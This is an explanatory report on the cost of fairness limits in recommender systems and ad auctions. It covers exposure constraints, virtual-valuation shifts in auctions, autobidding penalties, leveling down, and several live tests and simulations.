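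The result for single recommendations may partly reflect how Seputis and colleagues set the limits, which count whole recommendations. The film data has 943 users and 1,680 films. If the researchers used all of this data, there were too few recommendations to show every film even once, so the highest minimum they could guarantee each film was zero, and the limits required nothing.

### When the platform misjudges what people want

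All these calculations assume that the platform knows the click rates. In the job-ad example, suppose it believes that women click on job ads 3% of the time when the true rate is 1%. Under equal exposure, it shows everyone job ads and expects to lose 10% of clicks. It actually loses 30%, whereas showing the ads to nobody would have lost only 20%. A system that keeps learning would soon correct this error.

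New users are a more persistent problem. On the two-item site where 75% of users prefer item 1, a platform that knows nothing about a new user assumes she is average, with a 5.5% chance of clicking on item 1 and 4.5% on item 2. Showing her item 2 instead of item 1 appears to lower the chance of a click by 1 point, compared with 2 points for someone known to prefer item 1. The platform therefore gives item 2 much of its guaranteed exposure by showing it to new users. The estimate is correct on average, so total clicks are as expected. But three-quarters of the new users prefer item 1, and their chance of clicking falls by twice as much as the platform estimated, while it rises for the others.

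Greenwood and colleagues prove that this can become extreme when there are many items. Without item limits, the worst-off user loses at most half of the attainable relevance when the system treats new users as average. With the strictest limits, that user can lose nearly all of it, because the system may never show new users the items they like best. This is a worst case, and it did not occur in the arXiv recommender. When the researchers hid the history of 10% of users, those users got poor recommendations with or without item limits, and the limits did not increase the average loss from the errors. With two other measures of fairness, however, that loss did rise when the limits were close to their strictest.

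Prediction errors can also make a platform look fairer than it is. Leshchikova and colleagues consider a platform that selects only people with high predicted interest, and whose predictions are noisier for one user group. More members of that group pass the cutoff by chance, so the group's exposure rises and an auditor who counted only impressions would see less skew, but the people selected are less interested on average.

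*FARE* (Chinta, Tran and Katukuri, 2026) describes a method developed at the bank JPMorganChase that adjusts the scores of content categories to give each a target share of the top position. The method multiplies each adjustment by the uncertainty of the prediction, on the theory that departing from an unreliable prediction sacrifices less relevance. This should keep the average loss low, but it probably also concentrates the adjustments on the users the platform knows least about.

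### What recent tests have measured

Most estimates of the lost relevance come from calculations on past data. *Calibrated Recommendations* notes that offline evaluation is still the most common approach in recommender research. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of systems that retrain on their own results, found that 29% of the studies it covered measured both performance and fairness, while 54% measured only performance. Live tests and industry research were also most likely to measure only performance.

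Chinta and colleagues report some of the smallest losses in relevance. They used records from a short-video service to predict users' interest in five categories of video, and aimed to give each category the top position 20% of the time. Before any adjustment, the categories' shares ranged from 15.1% to 23.3%. Their method brought every category within 0.4 points of its target, and predicted engagement fell by 0.19%. On synthetic data with a wider initial spread, from 11.5% to 28.0%, the loss was 2.64%. Always promoting the category furthest behind, regardless of clicks, led to a loss of 11.74%.

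The figure of 0.19% probably understates how much relevance is lost to fairness limits, because the comparison system already chose almost at random and had little relevance to lose. It added random variation to its predictions of interest rather than simply showing the category with the highest one, and the categories came out close to equal even before the adjustment. When the researchers applied their method, the top category changed on about 80% of page views, as expected from two unrelated random draws among five equally likely categories. The researchers also did not show the adjusted rankings to any users.

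Live tests are more informative because real users respond to the change. VolunteerMatch, a website that connects volunteers with nonprofits, kept ranking the same few opportunities at the top. Some organizations had far more potential volunteers than they needed while others struggled to find any (Stanford University, 2026). *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* reports on a replacement that lowers an opportunity's score after each connection with a volunteer. In the Dallas–Fort Worth area and Southern California, the number of opportunities that got at least one connection in a week rose by about 8%, and the total number of connections did not fall significantly. Many volunteers were probably willing to choose something further down the list, so favoring a few opportunities had gained little.

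Viewers tend to give high ratings to channels they already know, so a system trained on ratings keeps recommending those channels. YouTube has tested a correction, described in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (Ren, Wu and colleagues, 2026), that divides each video's predicted rating by the average prediction for videos equally familiar to the viewer. In live tests, viewers spent a larger share of their time on content new to them, and total watch time stayed about the same. The size of the shift is uncertain because several of the paper's confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates. YouTube has since adopted the method.

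These live tests changed how exposure was divided among items or kinds of content. None of them required two user groups, such as men and women, to see similar content. The best available numbers for that kind of limit are still calculations, such as those by Leshchikova and colleagues, and they depend on how much the groups' tastes differ on a particular site.

### When a limit costs nothing or helps

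If a platform uses the same click estimates to choose items and to measure the result, a limit can never appear to improve that result, because any policy the limit allows was also available without it. At best, an offline calculation of this kind shows no loss, which happens when the limit allows the policy the platform already prefers or another that does equally well.

In a live system, a limit can increase clicks if the platform's estimates are wrong. In the job-ad example, suppose the platform believes women click on job ads 3% of the time, but the true rate is 5%. Without limits, it never shows women these ads, so it never discovers its mistake, and the average click rate stays at 5%. If exposure must be equal, it shows everyone job ads and expects the average to fall to 4.5%, but the average rises to 5.5%. The gain comes from forcing the platform to explore, and it would disappear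 once the platform learned the true rate, because it would then show women job ads even without the limit.

A platform that picks the item with the highest estimated relevance tends to pick items whose estimates are too high. Moving a user to the item it ranks second therefore loses less relevance on average than the platform predicts, and sometimes increases it. This effect should be largest on platforms that have little data about each item and do little exploration.

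A test on the Japanese job platform Timee may be an example. Timee's users save job listings they like and receive a notice when the employer posts a shift. The platform used to recommend the listings each worker was most likely to save. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) replaced this with a system that limits each listing's exposure according to how many shifts it offers and how many go unfilled. In simulations, the new system raised the share of job seekers who found work from 57.6% to 70.0%, but workers saved fewer listings.

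Timee then used it for a month in Aomori prefecture while neighboring Iwate kept the old system. Compared with Iwate, Aomori gained about nine matches a day between workers and shifts (standard error 4.4). Timee does not disclose the usual number, so the relative size of this gain is hard to judge. The number of saved listings did not change significantly. The probability that a recommendation led to a save rose by 0.5 percentage points, even though only the old system was designed to maximize it. This improvement was small, since about 37% of the recommendations in the data led to a save.

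Sekiya and colleagues suggest that workers responded to seeing fewer repeats. The simulation had assumed that repeats did not affect a worker's chance of saving a listing. But repetition seems to explain little of the gain. Workers in Aomori had seen a recommended listing on an average of 1.19 earlier days, compared with 1.35 in Iwate, and the paper's estimates imply that each extra day reduced the chance of a save by only about 0.3 points during the test. The difference in repeats would therefore account for roughly 0.05 points of the 0.5-point gain. Because the test had only one prefecture on each side, a local change unrelated to the recommender could also have contributed.

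Matches increased because the old system had maximized saves, and workers often saved listings that rarely offered any shifts. A limit that directs attention to jobs with vacancies can reduce saves and still help workers find jobs. Similarly, Seputis and colleagues found that moderate item limits increased simulated sales because popular products sold out less quickly. The total value of sales also increased, but they had assumed that less popular products were worth more, which favors the limits.

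Such gains depend on whether the limit happens to correct the particular error. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) makes this point about platforms that match users with one another and try to retain them. Giving people exposure in proportion to their expected matches improves retention only if it is the amount they need to remain active. A popular user may leave after losing exposure, while an unpopular user who gains some may still get too few matches to stay.

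## How can exposure be balanced when advertisers bid for it?

A platform can change what people see on a news feed by changing how it selects content. The outcome of an ad auction also depends on advertisers' bids, so a limit on exposure changes who wins and what the winner pays.

### Who wins and what they pay

In the earlier auction example, an ad worth 6 cents per showing ($1.50 per click, with a 4% chance of a click) beat one worth 5 cents. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up, so this winner pays $1.25 per click, since 4% of $1.25 is 5 cents. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes this pricing rule as widely adopted.

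Under this rule, advertisers do best by bidding what a showing is worth to them, because an advertiser's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. A higher bid would only add wins at prices above the showing's value, and a lower bid would only lose showings that were worth buying. Economists call such an auction truthful. Below, values are in cents per showing and include the probability of a click.

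A plain second-price auction doesn't always earn the platform the most. In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson worked out which truthful auction has the highest expected revenue. It replaces each advertiser's value *v* with a virtual valuation,

φ(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*),

where *F*(*v*) is the probability that the advertiser's value for a random user is below *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the probability density at *v*.

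Suppose an employer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 10 cents. The formula then gives 2*v* − 10, so a value of 8 cents has a virtual valuation of 6 cents. This is the revenue the platform gains per additional sale if it offers the employer a fixed price of 8 cents and then lowers it slightly. At 8 cents, the employer buys 40% of the time and the platform earns 3.2 cents per page view. At 7.9 cents, the employer buys 42% of the time and the platform earns 3.318 cents. The additional sales bring in only about 5.9 cents each (6 in the limit of tiny price changes), because the platform also charges less for the sales it would have made anyway.

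Myerson's auction gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest virtual valuation, or leaves it empty if all of them are negative. The highest bid wins when every advertiser's values follow the same distribution, but it can lose when the distributions differ. For example, a retailer whose value *v* is uniformly distributed between 10 and 15 cents has a virtual valuation of 2*v* − 15. At 11 cents, that is 7, which only ties with an employer whose value of 8.5 cents also gives a virtual valuation of 7. This rule makes the stronger bidder pay more when it wins.

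### A fixed shift for each user group

The audience limits of Celis and colleagues require each user group to make up between ℓ and *u* of an ad's impressions. They proved that the truthful auction with the highest revenue under these limits is Myerson's with one change. For each advertiser *i* and user group *j*, it adds a fixed amount α*ᵢⱼ* to the virtual valuation, and the slot goes to the advertiser with the highest

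φ*ᵢⱼ*(*v*) + α*ᵢⱼ*.

The proof assumes that advertisers' values are independent and that virtual valuations always increase with value. It uses a Lagrange multiplier for each limit. Showing an ad to one more woman moves it toward its required share by the same amount, regardless of who she is or what anyone bids for her, so the shift is an equal credit for every such impression.

Suppose the employer above competes with one retailer, and men and women each account for half of page views. The employer's value is spread evenly from 5 to 10 cents for both. The retailer's value is also 5 to 10 cents for men, but 10 to 15 cents for women. A rule requires women to be half of the job ad's audience but does not apply to the retailer's ad. The job ad meets this rule with shifts of +2.5 cents for women and −2.5 cents for men. The table shows one page view by a woman and one by a man.

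| | A woman's page view | A man's page view |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's value | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Retailer's value | 11.5 | 8 |
| Virtual valuations (employer / retailer) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 6 |
| Winner and price without shifts | Retailer pays 11 | Employer pays 8 |
| Employer's shifted valuation | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Winner and price with shifts | Employer pays 7.75 | Retailer pays 7.25 |

The winner still pays the lowest value at which it would have won, so the auction remains truthful. On the woman's page view, the platform gets 7.75 cents instead of 11. It recovers some of the lost revenue on other page views, because the retailer now has to beat a stronger rival. If the retailer had valued the same woman at 13 cents, it would have kept the slot and paid 12.25 cents instead of 11.

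Without shifts, the job ad wins 50% of men's page views and 12.5% of women's. With them, it wins 28.1% of each, and the platform's revenue falls by 2.8%. If the platform ignored the bids and handed over the same number of slots at random, its revenue would fall by 9.8%. The shifts lose less revenue because they change the winner only where the two virtual valuations were already close. They also let the employer keep competing hardest for the women most likely to want the job.

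### Finding the shifts

Finding the right shift is easy with one restricted ad and two user groups. A real platform needs a shift for every combination of advertiser and group, and each shift changes the effect of the others.

The usual approach is to take small steps in whichever direction increases revenue. This is only sure to work if the problem is convex, which here means that revenue has a single peak and the region allowed by the limits has no dents or gaps. The problem isn't convex in terms of the shifts. Celis and colleagues give an example with two advertisers whose virtual valuations are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. As one advertiser's shift rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, revenue falls from 1.50 to 1.37, 1.20 and 1.10. The loss from each further unit first grows and then shrinks, so the revenue curve bends both ways.

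They avoid this by expressing the problem in terms of coverage, the share of page views on which each ad wins each user group. In the same example, revenue is 1.50, 1.49, 1.45 and 1.38 when the favored advertiser wins 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of page views, so each step now loses more revenue than the last. This pattern holds in general because, given two auctions with different coverage, the platform can toss a coin before each page view to decide which to run. That gives it the average of their coverage and the average of their revenue, and the best auction for that average coverage must earn at least as much. The limits are also simple in these terms, since they only compare sums of coverage.

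The algorithm takes a small step toward coverage with higher revenue and moves back to the nearest coverage the limits allow. It then searches for the shifts that produce this coverage, and repeats. That search isn't convex either, but it has no false solutions where the algorithm could get stuck. For any coverage there is exactly one set of shifts, once one advertiser's shifts are set to zero. (Adding the same amount to every advertiser's score changes nothing.)

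The proven bound on the algorithm's number of steps grows with at least the seventh power of the number of advertisers, so doubling the number of advertisers multiplies the bound by at least 128. The algorithm may be much faster in practice. The proof also requires every advertiser to have some chance of winning every user group, a condition Celis and colleagues expect to hold in any real setting. That condition would fail for a clothing retailer that targets only women, the kind of advertiser they use to explain the problem.

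### The test on Yahoo's bids

Celis and colleagues tested the method on bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo's 1,000 most popular search keywords between June 2002 and June 2003. The data contains nothing about the people who searched, so the researchers used keywords in place of user groups. For pairs of keywords that shared at least two advertisers, they limited how each advertiser's wins could be split between the two keywords.

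The test used only the 3,282 of 14,380 such pairs that did not already satisfy a floor of 30%. Even when each advertiser had to win both keywords equally often, the auction's revenue was less than 5% below that of Myerson's unrestricted auction. Results were similar for sets of up to six keywords.

They also measured how much the distribution of winners changed by adding up the absolute changes in each advertiser's share of all impressions and halving the total. The result was below 0.05, so a net of less than 5% of impressions moved from one advertiser to another. The share of impressions that showed a different ad could be larger, because an advertiser's losses in one group can be offset by gains in another. In the employer and retailer example, the job ad loses 44% of its male impressions but gains most of them back among women, so the measure is only 0.03.

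An example in the paper helps explain why both numbers are small. Suppose one advertiser bids $1.05 for men and $0.95 for women, while another bids $1.00 for everyone. The first ad goes to all the men and the second to all the women. If each ad must instead reach half of each group, both keep the same number of impressions, and the average winning bid falls from $1.025 to $1.00, or 2.4%. Balancing exposure reduces revenue only slightly when a large skew comes from a small difference in bids.

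The Yahoo test therefore provides little evidence about the cost of balancing ads between men and women. That cost depends on how differently advertisers value the two groups, and bids on two related keywords may differ by more or less than those values do. The method also treats each bid as the advertiser's true value, but Chawla and Jagadeesan point out that Yahoo ran first-price auctions in those years. An advertiser who must pay its own bid has a reason to bid below its true value.

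The simulated advertisers also draw their bids from the same distributions before and after the limits, whereas a real employer or retailer might bid differently or leave. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't account for real campaigns starting and ending at different times. A platform would probably have to keep recalculating the shifts.

### Leaving the adjustment to advertisers

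Nasr and Tschantz argue for letting advertisers balance their own audiences through their bids in the existing auction, because a platform may be unwilling to redesign the auction that brings in its revenue.

Suppose an advertiser values every impression at 20, while the highest rival bid is 21 for women and 5 for men. The numbers of men and women who see its ad may never differ by more than one. The next three users are a woman and then two men. If the advertiser bids 20 each time, it is outbid for the woman, wins the first man for a gain of 15, and has to skip the second. If it bids 22 for the woman, it pays 21, a loss of 1, but can then win both men, for a total gain of 29.

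Underbidding can also be the best strategy. When the advertiser expects two men in a row and may take only one, it should bid less than 20 for the first, since it can wait for a cheaper one. In general, Nasr and Tschantz prove that the best bid is the impression's value plus the (discounted) difference between the advertiser's expected later gains if it wins and if it loses. On a 2013 laptop, computing these amounts in advance took less than ten minutes, and each bid then took two microseconds.

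In simulations with one restricted advertiser in each auction, the exchange running the auctions kept at least 99.3% of its usual revenue, and in most cases lost nothing. Its revenue rose as more advertisers adopted the limits, because these advertisers overbid more often than they underbid. The simulations used the same Yahoo data, with invented genders and identical bids for men and women, as well as artificial bids in which rivals valued reaching women about three times as highly as reaching men.

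The cost falls mainly on the advertiser, which in the example pays 21 for an impression worth 20 to it. By contrast, under the shifts of Celis and colleagues, the employer paid 7.75 cents for an impression worth 8.5 cents. An employer that pays extra to be fair is also at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. To balance exposure itself, the employer must know each user's gender and bid by it, which platforms may not allow for job ads, as Lambrecht and Tucker found on Facebook.

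### Automated bidding

Few advertisers set a bid for each impression themselves. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes automated bidding as the prevalent way to manage ad campaigns. The advertiser sets a budget or a target return, and software turns this into bids. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* describes a method in which each further requirement, such as a maximum cost per customer, adds a Lagrange multiplier to the bidding formula, and the software adjusts these multipliers throughout the campaign.

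A required audience mix can be one more such term. Celli, Kroer and colleagues (2021), in *The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets*, derived the bid

(*v* − λ) / (1 + μ),

where μ slows down spending so that the budget lasts and λ is a penalty for the user's group. Suppose an impression is worth 10 cents and μ is 0.25, so the ordinary bid is 8 cents. If the ad has reached too many men, the software might set λ to 2 for men and −2 for women, which changes the bids to 6.4 and 9.6 cents. After each auction, it compares the campaign's spending and audience with their targets and updates both numbers.

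The penalty is much like the shifts of Celis and colleagues, since both add a fixed amount for each user group. But the software estimates the penalty during the campaign, without data on rivals' bids, and the target is a goal rather than a strict limit. The auction stays the same. Meta's system for balancing certain ads also adjusts bids, but with a multiplier.

Celli and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook, tested the method on a million ad requests from one campaign at a large internet advertising company. They grouped users by the type or manufacturer of their mobile device. In the harder test, three manufacturers accounted for about 50%, 30% and 20% of the requests, and the target shares were 10%, 30% and 60%. The method stayed close to the target over a few thousand requests. Ordinary budget software won a mix of impressions that was further from the target than the mix of incoming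 requests. When the researchers made prices differ widely between groups, the ordinary software won impressions only from the cheapest group.

The same could happen to an employer's campaign if women cost more to reach. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists adjusting bids by gender as a possible remedy. But the test covered one campaign while the rest of the market stayed fixed. If thousands of campaigns adjusted their bids for balance, each would change the prices the others face. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* notes that research on how automated bidders interact has mostly considered limits on budget and return.

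### Fair advertisers and an unfair result

Some skew arises even when every advertiser behaves fairly. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved this for a single ad slot. They call an advertiser fair if it treats people alike when they are alike for its purposes, such as equally qualified candidates for a job.

Suppose an employer bids for each of two equally qualified women with probability 80%. A grocery delivery service bids for the first, who has children, with probability 70% and for the second with probability 10%, and it always outbids the employer. The first woman sees the job ad with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Checking each advertiser separately would not reveal the problem, because each is fair by its own standard. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two kinds of ads and any rule for who wins when both bid,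 there are fair advertisers whose competition has an unfair result, provided that people differ in how well each kind of ad suits them.

As a simple remedy, they propose drawing one advertiser at random and letting only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If both advertisers are equally likely to be drawn, each woman sees the job ad 40% of the time. But the slot is then often empty. In this example, the two advertisers fill it 60% of the time under the remedy, compared with 88% when they compete.

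Balancing men and women does not solve the problem either. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer that bids more for all women because it is reaching too few. It wins more of the women whom other advertisers value little, but still loses new mothers to advertisers of household goods. The shifted auction has the same weakness. In the employer and retailer example, even with the shift, the job ad cannot win the quarter of women's page views that the retailer values at more than 13.75 cents. If all of mothers' page views were in that quarter, no mother would see the job ad, even though its audience would be perfectly balanced by gender.

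Celis and colleagues' method could treat mothers as a separate user group. But each added trait multiplies the number of groups, and Dwork and Ilvento note that collecting data on parental status for employment may be illegal.

### Auctions that treat similar people alike

Chawla and Jagadeesan base individual fairness on how similarly advertisers value two users, so it needs no user groups. Showing ads with probability proportional to their value satisfies it, but this works badly when there are many advertisers. If one advertiser values a user at 100 cents and a hundred others value the same user at 10 cents each, the highest bidder's ad appears only 9% of the time. The auction then achieves 18% of the value it would have achieved by always showing that ad.

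Their alternative, inverse proportional allocation, first assigns the whole slot to every ad. Since the ads can't all have it, the method then removes the excess in proportion to the inverse of each ad's value, so low bidders lose the most. In the same example, the best ad appears 90% of the time and the auction achieves 91% of the attainable value. With any number of advertisers, the auction achieves at least 75% of the attainable value.

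The inverse method has a weaker guarantee, though. If two users' values differ by at most 10%, their chances of seeing an ad can differ by up to 17.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 under proportional allocation. A proportional rule that squares the values first limits the difference to 9.5 points but would achieve only 55% of the value here, so the inverse method still looks like the better compromise when there are many low bidders.

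Chawla and Jagadeesan also used the Yahoo data, again with keywords in place of users. When the bids of advertisers shared by two keywords differed by less than 10%, giving the slot to the highest bidder still produced completely different winners at least 30% of the time. Versions of the inverse method achieved 92% to 98% of the attainable value to advertisers. Celis and colleagues measured the platform's revenue instead, so the loss of under 5% that they found isn't directly comparable.

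Small differences for single ads can add up. If Alice is 3 percentage points less likely than Bob to see each of ten ads for high-paid jobs, she is 30 points less likely to see any such ad on a given page view. An advertiser could cause this on purpose by splitting one ad into ten. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2019) therefore applies the limit to every set of ads taken together. Proportional allocation satisfies this stricter rule, but the inverse method doesn't always. *ProportionNet* (2020) uses neural networks to design auctions that balance revenue against this kind of fairness, and *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) extends fairness between similar users to pages with several ad slots.

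None of these rules would help the mothers in the earlier example. Retailers bid far more for them than for other women, so they don't count as similar to other women in the auction, which may show them very different ads. Chawla and colleagues think showing everyone the same number of job ads would be a poor solution. If Alice wants a job and Bob wants a credit card, showing each of them both kinds of ads half the time is equal, but worse for both than showing each the ads they want.

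They propose instead that users name the categories they care about, and that each user see at least as many ads from those categories as anyone else. Within a category, similar people must see a similar mix, so that one person doesn't get all the ads for high-paid jobs. A mother who named only jobs would see as many job ads as any other user, however much retailers bid for her. If she also named household goods, the guarantee would cover only the combined number of ads, and retailers could again win most of them.

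## Who bears the cost, and can every group end up with less?

In the earlier auction with one employer and one retailer, showing the job ad equally often to men and women cost the platform 2.8% of its revenue. The rule also changed what the two advertisers gained and what users saw. The table shows these effects for 1,000 page views, half of them by women. An advertiser's gain is what its impressions are worth to it minus what it pays.

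| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's revenue | $84.38 | $82.03 |
| Employer's gain | $4.69 | $3.52 |
| Retailer's gain | $14.06 | $14.45 |
| Employer's average price per impression | 7.0 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Men's page views that show the job ad | 50% | 28.1% |
| Women's page views that show the job ad | 12.5% | 28.1% |

The platform loses the most money, but the employer loses a quarter of its gain. The retailer gains slightly because it wins more men at low prices. Women see more than twice as many job ads as before, men see a little over half as many, and the total number of job ads seen falls by 10%.

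A limit can therefore reduce the platform's revenue, raise the price advertisers pay, and leave users with less relevant ads or without opportunities they would otherwise have seen. One of these losses can occur without the others. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test of an ad for science careers, women saw the ad less often than men but were more likely to click on it. Balancing its delivery between men and women would probably have made the ad more relevant on average, but would have cost somebody money. A man who sees a retailer's ad instead of a job ad may be just as likely to click on it, in which case he loses no relevance but may miss a job.

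### When the cheapest equality is zero

In the earlier job-ad example, one way to equalize exposure was to show job ads to nobody. This is leveling down, or making groups equal by giving the better-served group less while the other gains nothing. Philosophers use it as an objection to the view that equality is valuable in itself, and Baumann and colleagues note that most measures of group fairness are based on that view.

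As in that example, an optimizer levels down when raising one group's exposure would lose more relevance or revenue than lowering the other's. Raising women's exposure can cause a large loss because they are less interested in the job ad or because a retailer bids more for them. Leveling down also requires that the rule restrict only the difference between the groups and that the platform have something else to put in the slot. Because tastes vary within each group, the smallest loss may instead come from lowering men's exposure partway and raising women's a little.

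### A simulation of three fairness rules

Baumann and colleagues modeled ad delivery as a single choice for each user between a "high-stakes" ad, such as a job ad, and something else. If the advertiser pays α per click and the user clicks with probability *p*, the ad is worth α*p* to the platform. The alternative is worth β, so without a fairness rule, the platform shows the ad whenever *p* exceeds β/α.

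Click probabilities came from a distribution with density *kp*^(*k* − 1) and average *k*/(*k* + 1), in which most people almost never click and a few are very likely to. For men, *k* was 0.05 in the main tests, which gives an average of 4.8%, and β was 0.03. The other parameters varied across four scenarios, with 30 runs per setting.

| Difference between men and women | Payment per click (α) | Women's average click probability | Value of the alternative for women (β) |
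|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 to 1 | 4.8% | 0.03 |
| Competition only | 0.2 | 4.8% | 0.03 to 1 |
| Interest only | 1 | 0.5% to 4.8% | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.2 | 1% | 0.03 to 1 |

When the groups did not differ, the fairness constraints cost nothing. When women were much less interested (0.5%), statistical parity cost the platform 4% of its earnings, while predictive parity cost about 0.01% and equality of opportunity cost a similarly small amount. These percentages apply only to auctions in which the high-stakes ad competes, not to all of a platform's revenue.

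The 400-fold difference is easier to understand from the model's formulas, which give the following results for that setting.

| | Exposure (men / women) | Would-be clickers reached (men / women) | Click rate (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 16.1% / 1.7% | 97.5% / 97.1% | 29% / 28% |
| Statistical parity | 13.1% / 13.1% | 95% / nearly 100% | 34% / 4% |

Without any fairness rule, the platform already reaches almost everyone who would click, and the click rates are nearly equal. The platform therefore loses little under equality of opportunity or predictive parity, which require almost no change. Statistical parity requires it to show the ad to more than seven times as many women, most of whom will not click. This also widens the gap in click rates from one point to about 30 points.

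The size of the difference seems to depend heavily on the assumed distribution. In the earlier example with three classes of users, equality of opportunity required showing the ad to 180 women and statistical parity to 200, so their costs would have been much closer. Baumann and colleagues also ran the scenarios with men's average click probability raised to about 28%. Fairness then cost more because the rules changed the decision for more users.

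### Leveling down in the simulation

Leveling down appeared when the groups differed only in what rival ads were worth, the case in which all three rules coincide. The next table applies the model's formulas to that case. In the last column, the total number of impressions must also stay the same as without the rule, a requirement that Baumann and colleagues tested. Percentages in parentheses are the platform's loss.

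| Value of the alternative for women | No rule (men / women) | Equal exposure | Equal exposure, same total impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9.0% / 9.0% | 9.0% (0%) | 9.0% (0%) |
| 0.10 | 9.0% / 3.4% | 5.5% (0.7%) | 6.2% (0.7%) |
| 0.25 | 9.0% / 0% | 1.8% (1.6%) | 4.5% (2.2%) |
| 0.40 | 9.0% / 0% | 0% (1.3%) | 4.5% (3.0%) |

As competition for women gets stronger, it becomes cheaper for the platform to take the ad away from men than to show it to women. In the last row, the platform shows the ad to nobody, so men lose access to it and women gain nothing. The platform's loss falls from 1.6% to 1.3% between the last two rows, so a low price of fairness can mean that the platform has stopped showing the ad. Baumann and colleagues found this leveling down both here and in the scenario that combined competition with different interests.

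Keeping the total constant prevents this. Women's exposure rises from zero to 4.5% and men's falls to the same level, while the platform's loss more than doubles. This shifts the burden of equal exposure from users to the platform.

The model has no auction, and every woman has the same β, so there are no women whom rivals happen to value little on a given day. A real platform could start with those women, which would make fairness cheaper, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, and would make complete leveling down less likely. The advertiser in the model has no budget and pays a fixed amount per click. In practice, a platform could recover its loss by charging advertisers more, and Baumann and colleagues warn that it may do so unless regulation prevents it. Finally, nobody in the model reacts, so the employer doesn't leave when its audience changes and the retailer doesn't change its bids.

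### Advertisers who leave

*Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) uses a model in which advertisers can react. Advertisers with fixed budgets buy impressions at prices that make supply equal demand, and they keep any money they don't spend.

A platform can enforce a limit in this market by changing prices. If an advertiser must reach men and women equally but prefers men, the platform taxes each impression it buys of a man and subsidizes each impression of a woman by the same amount. The right tax is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, so it works much like the fixed shifts in the auction of Celis and colleagues. An advertiser that buys equal numbers of both pays as much in tax as it receives in subsidy, so its loss comes from buying an audience it values less.

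The platform can set the tax without knowing what impressions are worth to advertisers, by comparing actual exposure with the limit after each round and adjusting the tax in proportion to the shortfall. In small simulated markets, average exposure came close to the limits within 50 rounds.

But an advertiser can leave even when the tax is chosen perfectly. In one of the paper's examples, four advertisers have $1 each and compete for two blocks of impressions, one for men and one for women. Two of them are employers. One would pay up to $1.50 for the women's block and 40 cents for the men's, and the other would pay the reverse. The other two advertisers are unrestricted, and each values its preferred block at $5. Each block costs $1.50, and each employer buys a third of the block it prefers.

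Now each employer must buy equal shares of both blocks. Together the blocks are worth $1.90 to each employer but cost $2 even without the employers' demand, so both employers leave. Job ads used to fill a third of each group's impressions, and now neither men nor women see any. Both groups end up with less, which is worse than the leveling down in the simulation, where women lost nothing. The platform's revenue falls from $3 to $2. The unrestricted advertisers gain because they get all the impressions at lower prices.

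Together, the two employers had already reached men and women equally. The damage came from applying the rule to each advertiser separately. The employers were also barely willing to buy at $1.50, so it took little to drive them out.

It is unclear how often this would happen. Peysakhovich and colleagues also simulated 100 random markets for each kind of rule, with eight advertisers and ten items, and never saw it. They explain that valuations followed the same distribution for both groups, so almost all advertisers kept spending their full budgets. That assumption is favorable, because advertisers value women and men differently in the cases that prompt these rules. An employer that can recruit through job boards instead would presumably leave more readily than these simulated advertisers.

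### A rule that raises revenue

Di Yuan, Manmohan Aseri and Tridas Mukhopadhyay reach a more optimistic result in *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, published in *Marketing Science*. Their model has an employer that values all users equally and a retailer that values one group of users more. Each advertiser decides how much to spend on each group and receives a share of that group's impressions equal to its share of the spending on that group.

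The paper compares three policies. With no restriction, both advertisers spend as they like. Under equal treatment, the employer must spend the same amount per person on both groups. Under equal exposure, the platform also promises to raise the employer's effective budget for any group that would otherwise see the job ad less often than the other.

Suppose an impression is worth 10 cents to the employer, while the retailer values an impression shown to a woman at 16 cents and one shown to a man at 4 cents. There are equal numbers of women and men. The paper's formulas give these results, with money in cents per available impression.

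| | No restriction | Equal treatment | Equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's impressions that show the job ad | 38.5% | 36.6% | 50% |
| Men's impressions that show the job ad | 71.4% | 73.2% | 50% |
| Platform's revenue | 4.51 | 4.39 | 5.00 |
| Employer's profit | 3.29 | 3.35 | 2.50 |
| Retailer's profit | 3.19 | 3.36 | 2.50 |

In this example, equal treatment widens the gap it is meant to close. Without restrictions, the employer spends more per woman than per man, because competition for women is closer and extra spending has more effect there. Equal treatment forbids this difference, so both advertisers compete less for women, the group for which they were most evenly matched, and the platform earns less. Equal treatment widens the gap and lowers revenue whenever the employer's value is above the geometric mean of the retailer's two values, which is √(16 × 4) = 8 cents here. Below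 that level, it narrows the gap and raises revenue.

Equal exposure works by changing how the retailer spends. If the retailer spends more on women, the platform tops up the employer's spending until the job ad's share among women matches its share among men, so the retailer gains nothing. To win more women, the retailer must also spend more on men, whom the employer used to win easily. In equilibrium, the retailer spends the same per person on both groups, and the platform never has to pay the top-up it promised.

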